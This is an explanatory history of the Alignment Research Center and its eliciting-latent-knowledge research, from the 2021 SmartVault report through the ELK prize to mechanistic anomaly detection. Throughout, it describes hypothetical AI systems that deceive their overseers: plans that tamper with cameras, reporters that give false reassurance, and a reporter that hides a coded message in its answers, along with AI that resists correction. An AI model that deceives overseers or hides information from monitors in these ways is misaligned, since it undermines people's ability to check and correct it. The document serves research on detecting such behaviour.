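# The Alignment Research Center from 2021 to 2026 and its work on eliciting latent knowledge

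## What the Alignment Research Center is and what it set out to solve

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment: roughly, how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. That April, Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, introduced it as a new organisation for "intent alignment research", and at that point he was its whole staff. (ARC has nothing to do with the ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests.)

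The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released its first major publication in December 2021. It posed a problem that ARC named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Five years later, ARC still refers visitors on its website to that report for an account of its agenda and methods.

Christiano ran ARC until 2024, when he left for the US government. His staff page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, lists him as head of AI safety at NIST's US AI Safety Institute, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models. He returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, with Jacob Hilton as vice president of research. Christiano also advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in September 2026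 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

ARC has stayed small. In December 2021, when it posted *ARC is hiring!*, it had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and worked from Berkeley, California. It now lists five full-time researchers and one person in operations. It also housed ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models, until 2023, when the team became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

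In December 2026 ARC is trying to work out how a neural network behaves on average from its internal structure, a problem that at first looks remote from latent knowledge. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. As ARC pointed out in *Competing with sampling* (2025), this is extremely slow if the behaviour in question is a catastrophe that very few inputs trigger. ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some method based on internal structure always does at least as well as sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December a counterexample to a stronger version of the conjecture, but it does not disprove the principle itself.

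According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), this work is meant to lead to a way of estimating how likely a model is to fail catastrophically and then training the model to lower that estimate. So the aim is still alignment, in Christiano's sense of the word.

### Intent alignment

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do". His typical bad case is a system that aims for a lot of paperclips in the long run, when humanity wants to flourish.

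The definition covers motive but not competence. If an assistant buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them, but he prefers oranges, she still counts as aligned because she was trying to do what he wanted. Learning more about his tastes would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. An aligned AI could likewise misread an instruction or miss a harmful side effect out of ignorance.

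Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to include questions such as what people ought to want or how to protect their values from manipulation. Christiano treats those as separate problems that probably need different techniques. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but his narrower definition determines what ARC works on. A perfect solution to intent alignment would leave the broader questions open, though people would have AI that tries to help answer them.

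ARC warns that powerful models could do harm if they were trying to manipulate and deceive people, and it aims to train models that are helpful and honest instead. Its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) addresses honesty while avoiding most of the difficulty of inspecting a machine's motives. The questions are about ordinary facts, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, so researchers don't have to establish what the AI is "trying" to do or whether a wrong answer amounts to a lie.

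### The diamond and the cameras

The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators (motors, locks and so on) and protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI operates them.

The AI has two parts. One is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault takes those actions. The other is a search procedure that tries many action sequences on the predictor and picks one whose predicted video looks good to a human. People set this standard by rating predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings so that the search can run quickly.

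This works well as long as people can follow the plans. But a powerful search will find plans that no human can follow. Some of those keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief replace it with a convincing fake, or interfere with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. The predicted video and the human rating are the same in either case, so nothing in the procedure steers the search away from plans that fool the camera. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping the thief, the search may well select one of those plans.

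Christiano and colleagues think it is worth installing more cameras, perhaps watching one another, and telling the raters to look harder, but they refuse to rely on these measures. The measures may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and there is something badly wrong with an arrangement in which the owner keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Developers could also decline to build systems that choose plans by their predicted results when people can't understand the plans. Christiano and colleagues worry that if such systems prove very effective, competition will probably lead somebody to deploy them anyway.

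Their own proposal starts from the predictor, which, it seems, has to take sabotage into account to forecast correctly what a sabotaged camera will show. In that sense it "knows" that the camera is no longer showing the room, though nothing in its predicted video reveals this. This is the latent knowledge of the title, and ELK is the problem of training the AI to report such knowledge truthfully, including where humans cannot check. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and trust the answer, she could reject a plan when the answer was "no", without understanding how the trick worked.

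The problem depends on the claim that the predictor "knows" what happened, which rests more on intuition than on proof. A predictor might conceivably have learned only that certain actions go with certain pictures, with no internal representation of why. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to clear cases, which they call the "narrow" version of ELK. They count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously false, and the model knows it is false. The last condition is most plausible when a model correctly predicts all the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

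Friedl (2026) and four co-authors formally defined ELK using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions and the facts of its environment affect one another. They describe ELK as the problem of training an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly, especially about variables hidden from the human it is dealing with, which is in substance the same as the 2021 description.

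### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues use the term "reporter" for a second output added to the network to answer questions. The reporter draws on the same internal computation that the predictor uses to model what is happening, but it produces answers instead of video.

Nobody can supply reliable answers to the hard questions, because those are the ones humans get wrong, so the natural method is to train the reporter on easy ones. A weak AI operates the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily enough for people to notice. People label these episodes, and researchers train the reporter to match the labels, hoping it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI takes over.

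However, at least two quite different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which. Given the values of the observed variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest. The two nets may contain different variables. A human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

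The direct translator is the reporter that ARC wants. It converts what the predictor has computed into the human's terms. In the diamond example, it searches the points in space for the diamond, checks which of the human's descriptions fits that location, and answers accordingly. This is harder in a real network, where nobody knows which internal quantities correspond to which human concepts. In *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, ARC names this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

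The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It uses only the action sequence and the video, including the predicted part, to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Let *a* be the action sequence, *v* the video and *z* the predictor's entire internal state. The direct translator answers a question *q* with some function D(*q*, *z*), and the human simulator with a function H(*q*, *a*, *v*). Training penalises a reporter whenever its answer differs from the human label. A person produced each label by drawing a conclusion from *a* and *v*, so the labels are the values of H and the human simulator is never penalised. The direct translator is penalised only where what the predictor represents as true differs from what the human believes. That never happens on questions easy enough for both to get right, so both reporters get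 a perfect score when trained on such questions.

Here is how the two would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in four situations:

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a human concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering | Obvious signs of tampering | No | No | No |
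| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the fourth row, which is also the only row that can't go into the training set with a correct label.

With more labels of the same kind, the human simulator and the direct translator still score equally well, and labelling errors make training favour the simulator. Suppose people mislabel 50 examples out of 10,000 because the video misled them. The human simulator reproduces all 50 mistakes and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator is penalised for answering those 50 correctly.

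Training would not necessarily produce a human simulator, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its penalty, can favor one solution over another with the same score. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce direct translation instead, since the predictor already understands the scene and putting that understanding into words might be the most natural way to answer. But they have no argument that guarantees this, and ARC rejects a method as soon as it can tell a plausible story in which the method fails.

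"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" takes the same attitude to an obvious objection, that real neural networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. It concedes that a real network would be a mess of shortcuts and special cases, with perhaps something like a Bayes net in places. But it argues that a method meant to work whatever goes on inside the model should also work in the simple case, and that a messier network is unlikely to make honesty any easier to train. This is a persuasive reason to reject the simple training method, but much weaker evidence of how often that method would fail in practice, which has to be tested by experiment.

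If training did produce a human simulator, the owner would have the same problem as before. The reporter would approve any plan that looked fine to a human, so the search could again select plans that fool the camera. She might be slightly worse off, since she would now also have the AI's false assurance that the diamond was safe.

### Chronology

The main events in ARC's history up to December 2026 are these:

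| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Paul Christiano announces ARC | Christiano |
| December 2021 | ARC publishes its report on eliciting latent knowledge | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2022 | ARC's evaluations team, ARC Evals, starts work | METR |
| December 2023 | ARC Evals leaves to become the independent nonprofit METR | METR |
| 2024 | Christiano moves to the US AI Safety Institute | NIST |
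| 2025 | ARC reorients its research towards outperforming random sampling | Alignment Research Center |
| 2026 | Christiano returns to ARC as executive director | Christiano |
| 4 December 2026 | ARC reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a strengthened form of its main conjecture | Hilton and colleagues |

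## Founding, the 2021 report on latent knowledge and the 2022 prize

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. He spent the next few months planning, doing some theoretical research, setting up the organisation and taking time off, and on 27 April he announced ARC. He wanted to build a small team working on theory. He thought there was a good chance that the work would bring big improvements in alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading AI labs would then put them into practice. He also expected ARC to eventually test the resulting techniques, help labs adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy.

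A few days later Christiano took questions online in *AMA*. Several other people had left OpenAI at about the same time, and someone asked him why. He replied that he had left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems in alignment. He had always expected to return to that kind of work eventually, and he didn't think OpenAI was the best place for it.

The new organisation was based on Christiano's view that there was about a 50-50 chance of finding an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should just work for aligning powerful AI systems. He thought this was his biggest disagreement with the people around him. The usual view in his community was that it probably wouldn't happen, but that he should try.

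By the end of the year ARC had a second researcher, Mark Xu. He and Christiano wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. LessWrong's index of posts about ARC, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, dates the report's release to 14 December 2021.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano had described his approach in *My research methodology* before the report appeared. He called an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on unknown facts, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they get bigger. He wanted a method that would work however those facts turned out, so he rejected a method as soon as he could tell a plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment.

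Christiano and colleagues turned this worst-case standard into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". One round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the human each reason about the world.
3. The builder describes what a good reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
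5. The builder can try to show that the breaker's case contradicts itself, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker must find another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder must propose another method. Both sides can leave details vague, but they should be able to fill them in if challenged, much as a mathematician could formalise an informal proof. The game can end with a method that has no known counterexample and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and makes it doubtful that ELK is possible.

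The rules make the builder's task difficult. The breaker can use any possible story, however unlikely. The builder's method can use only a little more computation than training the same AI without any safeguard, because developers would have a strong incentive to skip a method that needed much more.

Christiano and colleagues accepted these terms because they feared that a method good enough for human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, because it let them use very simple examples and move on without waiting for experimental results.

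### Better training data

The first proposal, training the reporter on easy questions, fails because the human simulator also gets a perfect score. The natural response is to get better labels.

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. She knows what she did to the camera, so she can correctly label cases that would deceive an observer. If she exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of, an observer who checks only three others finds nothing wrong, and a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer. But the breaker can describe a more thorough simulator that checks all hundred. Its answers match the operator's labels, but it still misses any attack based on something no human understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets a thief corrupt the camera's memory.

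The builder might then try to improve what humans understand by giving them AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest. Even so, gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than any process that people can follow. A network that predicts how a protein folds might take far less compute to train than one that can explain why it folds that way. With limited compute, the predictor could contain knowledge that the humans and their assistants lack, and a reporter that simulates the assisted humans would miss tampering that depends on that knowledge.

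A more speculative option is imitative generalisation, which uses machine learning to search for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best model for prediction might not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. People could then use it to predict the video but not to label anything else.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough, and that training would have to take account of how the reporter arrives at its answers. The usual tool for this is a regulariser, an extra penalty in the training objective. Training then minimises

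L + λR,

where L is the penalty for wrong answers, R is the extra penalty and λ sets how much R counts. If the labels contain no errors, the human simulator and the direct translator have the same L. Training should therefore favour whichever has the lower R, and the builder's job is to find an R that is always lower for the direct translator.

One candidate for R is complexity. The direct translator seems to have a shorter description than the human simulator, because it only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons. But the breaker can make the predictor as large as he likes without enlarging the human model, and the translator may grow with the predictor until it is longer than the simulator.

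Christiano and colleagues worked this out more precisely for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to simple rules. In their version, the predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or drift across the grid. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length rises in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only has to describe how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

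Penalising computing time runs into a similar problem, because answering even one question honestly may require consulting many parts of a very large predictor. This counterexample is weaker, though, because it assumes that the training questions never force the human simulator to do a very hard calculation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a cleverly chosen set of questions on which honesty would be the faster policy.

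Their next proposal shows a full round of the game. The predictor works in stages and produces the finished video last. A direct translator can tell what happened to the diamond from an earlier stage, but a human simulator needs the video to work out what a viewer would conclude. So the builder proposes to penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

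Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Long after he has gone, the screen rips, and the tear shows up on the video. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the viewer will see a tear. The direct translator gets a smaller penalty because it finishes first.

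The breaker responds with a more careful robber. He first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and he will carry out the theft only if he can do it undetected. Once he has finished with the camera, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter might stop and answer "yes" when it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will think so. On questions that humans get right, this shortcut is just as accurate and sometimes faster, so training could favour it. With the careful robber, the reporter would answer "yes" even though he might still take the diamond, which is the false reassurance that the builder wanted to prevent.

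The breaker wins, but he has to give up the pure human simulator. His new reporter does some direct translation internally and adds a bad shortcut. Christiano and colleagues saw this as progress because, if training had to produce a direct translator somewhere inside the reporter, researchers might be able to extract it.

They also tried comparing the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him, which happens 1% of the time. Suppose also that some innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, is the first step in corrupting the camera. When this action occurs, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while a human who doesn't know the mechanism puts it at 1%.

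The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A human would see two equally likely explanations for a diamond that looks safe, tampering and a successful defence, and either one makes the other unnecessary. So the human simulator reports tampering in about 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in another 25%, but hardly ever both together. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, without this conflict between the two answers. The missing overlap in the simulator's answers is a sign of human guesswork, and training could penalise it even though each answer looks reasonable on its own.

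A bad reporter could in principle adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would first have to identify where human expectations are wrong, and running an enormous predictor repeatedly to do so might take more computation than answering honestly. The breaker responds that the reporter could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, a model only twice the size of the human's could require little computation and still reveal many of the same errors. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this argument was "very far from watertight", and they thought some consistency check might yet give honesty a large advantage.

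### What the method gains and what it can miss

Working this way, ARC could consider many training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. It could also study failures that current models are too weak to show, which matters if there will be little time between the first clear examples and the point at which someone urgently needs a solution.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may completely miss methods that exploit important structure in realistic models. The penalty on complexity, for example, fails when human concepts are very complicated functions of what goes on inside the predictor. If real networks stored "the diamond is in the room" in a single neuron, direct translation would be simple and the penalty might work well. ARC would still have rejected it, because someone could describe a network that did not store the concept so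 simply.

Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and has only a weak connection to real risks. Christiano and colleagues agreed with much of this. They thought that many questions in alignment theory would prove badly posed, and that researchers need something to play the role that proof or experiment plays elsewhere. They argued that the game does this because both sides use strategies and counterexamples that they can make precise, and when they can't, they count it as a failure and learn from it. This is a good answer to the concern about rigour, but it doesn't show how often a method would fail in practice.

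Other people were optimistic that the problem would never need a worst-case solution. They thought that reporters trained on easy questions might generalise to hard ones, or that developers might be able to use only weaker AI systems, whose work people can check, until those systems had helped to solve alignment. Christiano and colleagues considered both outcomes possible but did not want to depend on them. They also expected theory to be useful even if either hope was right, because it would help experimenters understand how a method could break and therefore what to measure.

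Another problem was that nobody had defined what it means for a model to "know" something. ARC didn't try to settle this first, because every counterexample it had found so far was a clear case. By the time a method was good enough for people to argue about whether the model really knew, ARC would have made a lot of progress. This was a reasonable way to start, although it still relied on human judgment to decide what a model knew.

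Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on the theory of alignment for years, had a more basic doubt. By ARC's account, most of them thought ARC's goal was out of reach without some kind of philosophical breakthrough. ARC replied that nobody had clearly described an obstacle that would defeat all the available approaches, and that hardly anyone had looked for an algorithm that worked in the worst case.

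### The ELK prize

ARC soon invited other people to propose training strategies. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy, with a deadline of 15 February 2022. Entries had to get past every counterexample ARC had already published, so that the breaker would need to invent a new one, but they didn't have to solve ELK.

Any proposal that met this standard would earn $5,000. The top award was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. ARC could add counterexamples to the list during the contest, and later entries had to address those as well. ARC also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made before the contest.

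The published list of conditions described a very unfavourable world. The predictor could be arbitrarily large yet have a short description, just as a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms. Translating its knowledge into human terms could be arbitrarily complicated. Simulating a human was easy, and some tampering left no trace that people would ever discover. An entrant could either find a method that worked under all these conditions or argue that they couldn't all be true at once.

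ARC judged 30 proposals from the first few weeks and gave out $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC as a researcher, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but could not take the money because he sat on ARC's board.

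The final figures came out in March, in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won more than $20,000. Every main family of proposals had a counterexample, including those that won prizes:

| Proposal | Why it might work | ARC's counterexample |
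|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same | The reporter uses the internal state as a source of randomness and picks any story that fits the video |
| Penalise a reporter that helps another model predict human behaviour | A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning | The reporter contains the same model in scrambled form |
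| Reward a reporter whose answers help another AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly when tampering becomes invisible | A tiny internal change, like adding the word "not", can mean a big change in the world |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | A direct translator and a human simulator need different parts | Fewer parts may be enough to tell what the human will believe |
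| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression could remove what the reporter needs to simulate a human | The compressor does the human simulation itself |
| Use the reporter to change one fact inside the predictor, then check the effects | Only real translation should give sensible effects | The reporter treats the change as a coded instruction and simulates a human who believes the new fact |
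| Train reporters for a series of stronger and stronger predictors | Each step should need only a small update to an honest reporter | A predictor can start to use a wholly new way of reasoning, which is easier to cover with a human simulator |
| Have the predictor pass part of its work to a model of human reasoning | An honest description should get the most useful work out of that model | The predictor describes a made-up situation that gets the model to do some other useful calculation |

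The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to make the reporter useful to another AI. In a typical version, a second model receives the reporter's answers and is used to predict the predictor's internal state. ARC first objected that a reporter could pass on a lot of information through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions that humans couldn't check. Entrants responded by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. ARC then supposed that the reporter could hide a code in its answers about details that the video leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would rule out the moon example, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details open.

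The Alignment Research Center called this a substantive extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this objection could defeat. It was less sure about compression. The ideal compressor might have to consider every possible world, and ARC did not know whether any program could approximate it without too much computation. It expected a realistic compressor to do some direct translation and some human simulation.

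The proposal for a series of reporters resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest while it is weak will stay honest as it improves, because small updates will be enough to keep it that way. ARC's counterexample depends on the predictor acquiring a new way of reasoning with no intermediate stages between it and the old one. That could happen, but ARC offered no evidence about how often it does in real networks.

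ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. The contest therefore made ARC's list of failures more thorough but produced neither a solution nor a proof that none exists. ARC both searched for counterexamples to the proposals and judged them, and it admitted that its standards had shifted somewhat between the first and second halves of the contest.

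### What ARC planned next

In the report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that there was a solution that worked in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how the whole problem looked.

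ARC planned to start with a problem it called ontology identification, where the predictor uses an orderly model of the world and the difficulty is matching that model to a human's. It credited researchers at MIRI with working on this long before ARC did. It would then turn to predictors that do some learning or planning internally. ARC couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. If it could handle all the simple cases, it would move on to messier systems and eventually to experiments.

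If someone gave them a powerful AI before this work was finished, they planned to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised is probably not simulating a human. They expected this stopgap to have some chance of working on fairly simple predictors, and almost none on large models that plan internally.

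The researchers had three main ideas for a real solution. The first was to combine the penalties with imitative generalisation to extract the direct translator from inside a bad reporter. The second was to specify only a few facts about a concept, for example that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and let the requirement of consistency determine the rest. The third, which excited them most but was also the vaguest, was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent.

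If a diamond is in the room after ten minutes, people expect it to be there after eleven, and a good reporter's answers should usually be consistent with this. Researchers could check for that consistency by running the whole system on many inputs. They could also explain it without all those runs if, for example, one neuron represented the diamond being there at ten minutes, another represented it being there at eleven, and the two were strongly connected. A human simulator's answers would be consistent for a different reason, because it searches for a story that a human would find coherent.

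If researchers could identify such reasons, they could train the reporter to have simple ones, or ones that come from the predictor's structure. They could also ask how much more likely a given reason would be if the reporter were matching up two models of the same reality than if it were random. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a "reason" is or exactly what they would do with one.

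## From latent knowledge to explanations of neural networks, 2022 to early 2025

During 2022 ARC shifted almost all of its research to one approach to ELK, studying why a reporter's answers are consistent. Christiano described the resulting plan that November in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which covers joint work with Mark Xu. Researchers would explain why the predictor behaves as it does, then check whether the explanation still holds on each new input, instead of training a reporter to answer questions.

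### The normal reason

In the SmartVault, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect many situations in which the predictor forecasts that the cameras will show the diamond, making sure that nobody has tampered with the cameras in any of them.
2. Find an explanation for why the predictor makes this forecast so often, in terms of its inputs and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
3. When the predictor makes the same forecast for a new plan, check whether that explanation accounts for it.
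4. If it doesn't, flag the plan and don't carry it out.

ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while MAD looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual.

A picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels. It stays almost the same from one frame to the next, and different cameras show consistent views of it. For a predictor that models physics in detail, the explanation for this consistency might be that light is bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that looks like it. The arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual explanation no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if someone tampers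 with the cameras, because they are no longer recording light from the diamond.

This plan doesn't involve training a reporter to match human answers, so nothing in training favours a human simulator. But people still have to put together a training set with almost no undetected tampering.

A small calculation shows why the cause of a reading matters. Suppose the vault has three sensors, each with a 1% chance of wrongly showing that the diamond is there after a theft. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, so an owner who sees three good readings can feel very safe.

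But suppose all three sensors send their readings through one recorder, and a thief corrupts it 0.5% of the time. Each sensor also fails by itself about 0.5% of the time, so its overall failure rate is still 1%. All three now fail together in about one in 200 thefts, 5,000 times as often as before. The owner can't tell this from the readings or from any one sensor's failure rate. She needs to know whether the readings agree because of the diamond or because of the recorder, and MAD is meant to determine this from the predictor's internal computation.

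### Estimating without proof

The plan needed a definition of "explanation", and ARC didn't have one. It thought causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research, might supply one. Its own attempt came the same month from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They started from a standard formula for the average of a product:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

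Here E means the average, and the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far X and Y tend to be high or low together. Someone who knows nothing about how X and Y are related can provisionally set the covariance to zero, use E[X]E[Y] as the estimate, and revise it if they later find a connection. This is the presumption of independence, which the mathematician Terence Tao had described in almost the same terms in 2012. The one-in-a-million figure for the sensors comes from this presumption, and a discovery like the shared recorder overturns it.

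Mathematicians often reason this way about primes. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N such pairs of primes below N and infinitely many overall. Accounting for the known connections between the two events raises the estimate by only about 30%. When Christiano and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that there were infinitely many such pairs, but mathematicians generally found the argument convincing.

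The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but nothing in the argument shows that anything is missing.

A heuristic estimator would be a program that reasons like this systematically. It would take a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and return a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). A program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator would always give a number, even with no arguments at all, and would update it as arguments came in. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to have six properties:

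| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | If someone can prove that X is at least zero, a matching argument keeps the estimate from being negative |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate alone |
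| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | With no reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

They didn't know of any estimator that had all six properties. Their best attempt took advice about which correlations to track, and it often produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

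They deliberately left out a seventh property, that each new argument should improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the original estimate was closer. So a valid argument can make the estimate worse by chance, and someone who wanted to mislead the estimator could pick such arguments.

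Christiano and colleagues suggested practising on Boolean circuits, which are simple and combine bits using operations such as AND and OR. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when ten intermediate bits are all 1. If each bit is 1 half the time and nothing seems to connect them, the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should be 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If someone shows that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double to about 1 in 512.

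Sampling could also distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², but it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, whereas an argument about the circuit's structure might do so quickly. Such an argument also partly explains why the probability has the value it does, and ARC needs this kind of explanation for MAD.

The Alignment Research Center has described this research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do, usually in terms people can follow. ARC doesn't want to depend on explanations people can follow, because a powerful model may use concepts that people have no words for. Formal verification means proving that a program has some property. A proof has to rule out every possible hidden correlation, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible for large networks.

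A heuristic explanation would fall between the two. Like a formal proof, it would be a mathematical object that a computer could find and use automatically. But it would only have to account for the correlations somebody had found, so it would be much easier to produce than a proof. It could also be badly wrong if it missed something like the shared recorder.

### Deciding which reasons are normal

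A large network probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe. Some may involve tampering, and researchers wouldn't know which. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* therefore proposes a cautious rule, which assumes only that the bad reasons account for less than some small share, ε, of the training cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases is "plausibly good". The rule treats a new case as suspicious if at least one plausibly good set fails to account for it.

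Suppose ε is 0.5% and the predictor has four reasons:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of training cases | Could a plausibly good set leave it out? | Result for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Accept |
| A locked door stops the thief | 9.7% | No | Accept |
| An unusual defence stops the thief | 0.2% | Yes | Flag |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | Yes | Flag |

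The rule catches the tampering, but it also flags the unusual defence. ARC thought false alarms about rare but familiar events would be manageable, but worried more about good plans that had never come up before. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, even an honest way of stopping a thief would be abnormal, and people want a powerful AI partly because it might think of defences they wouldn't.

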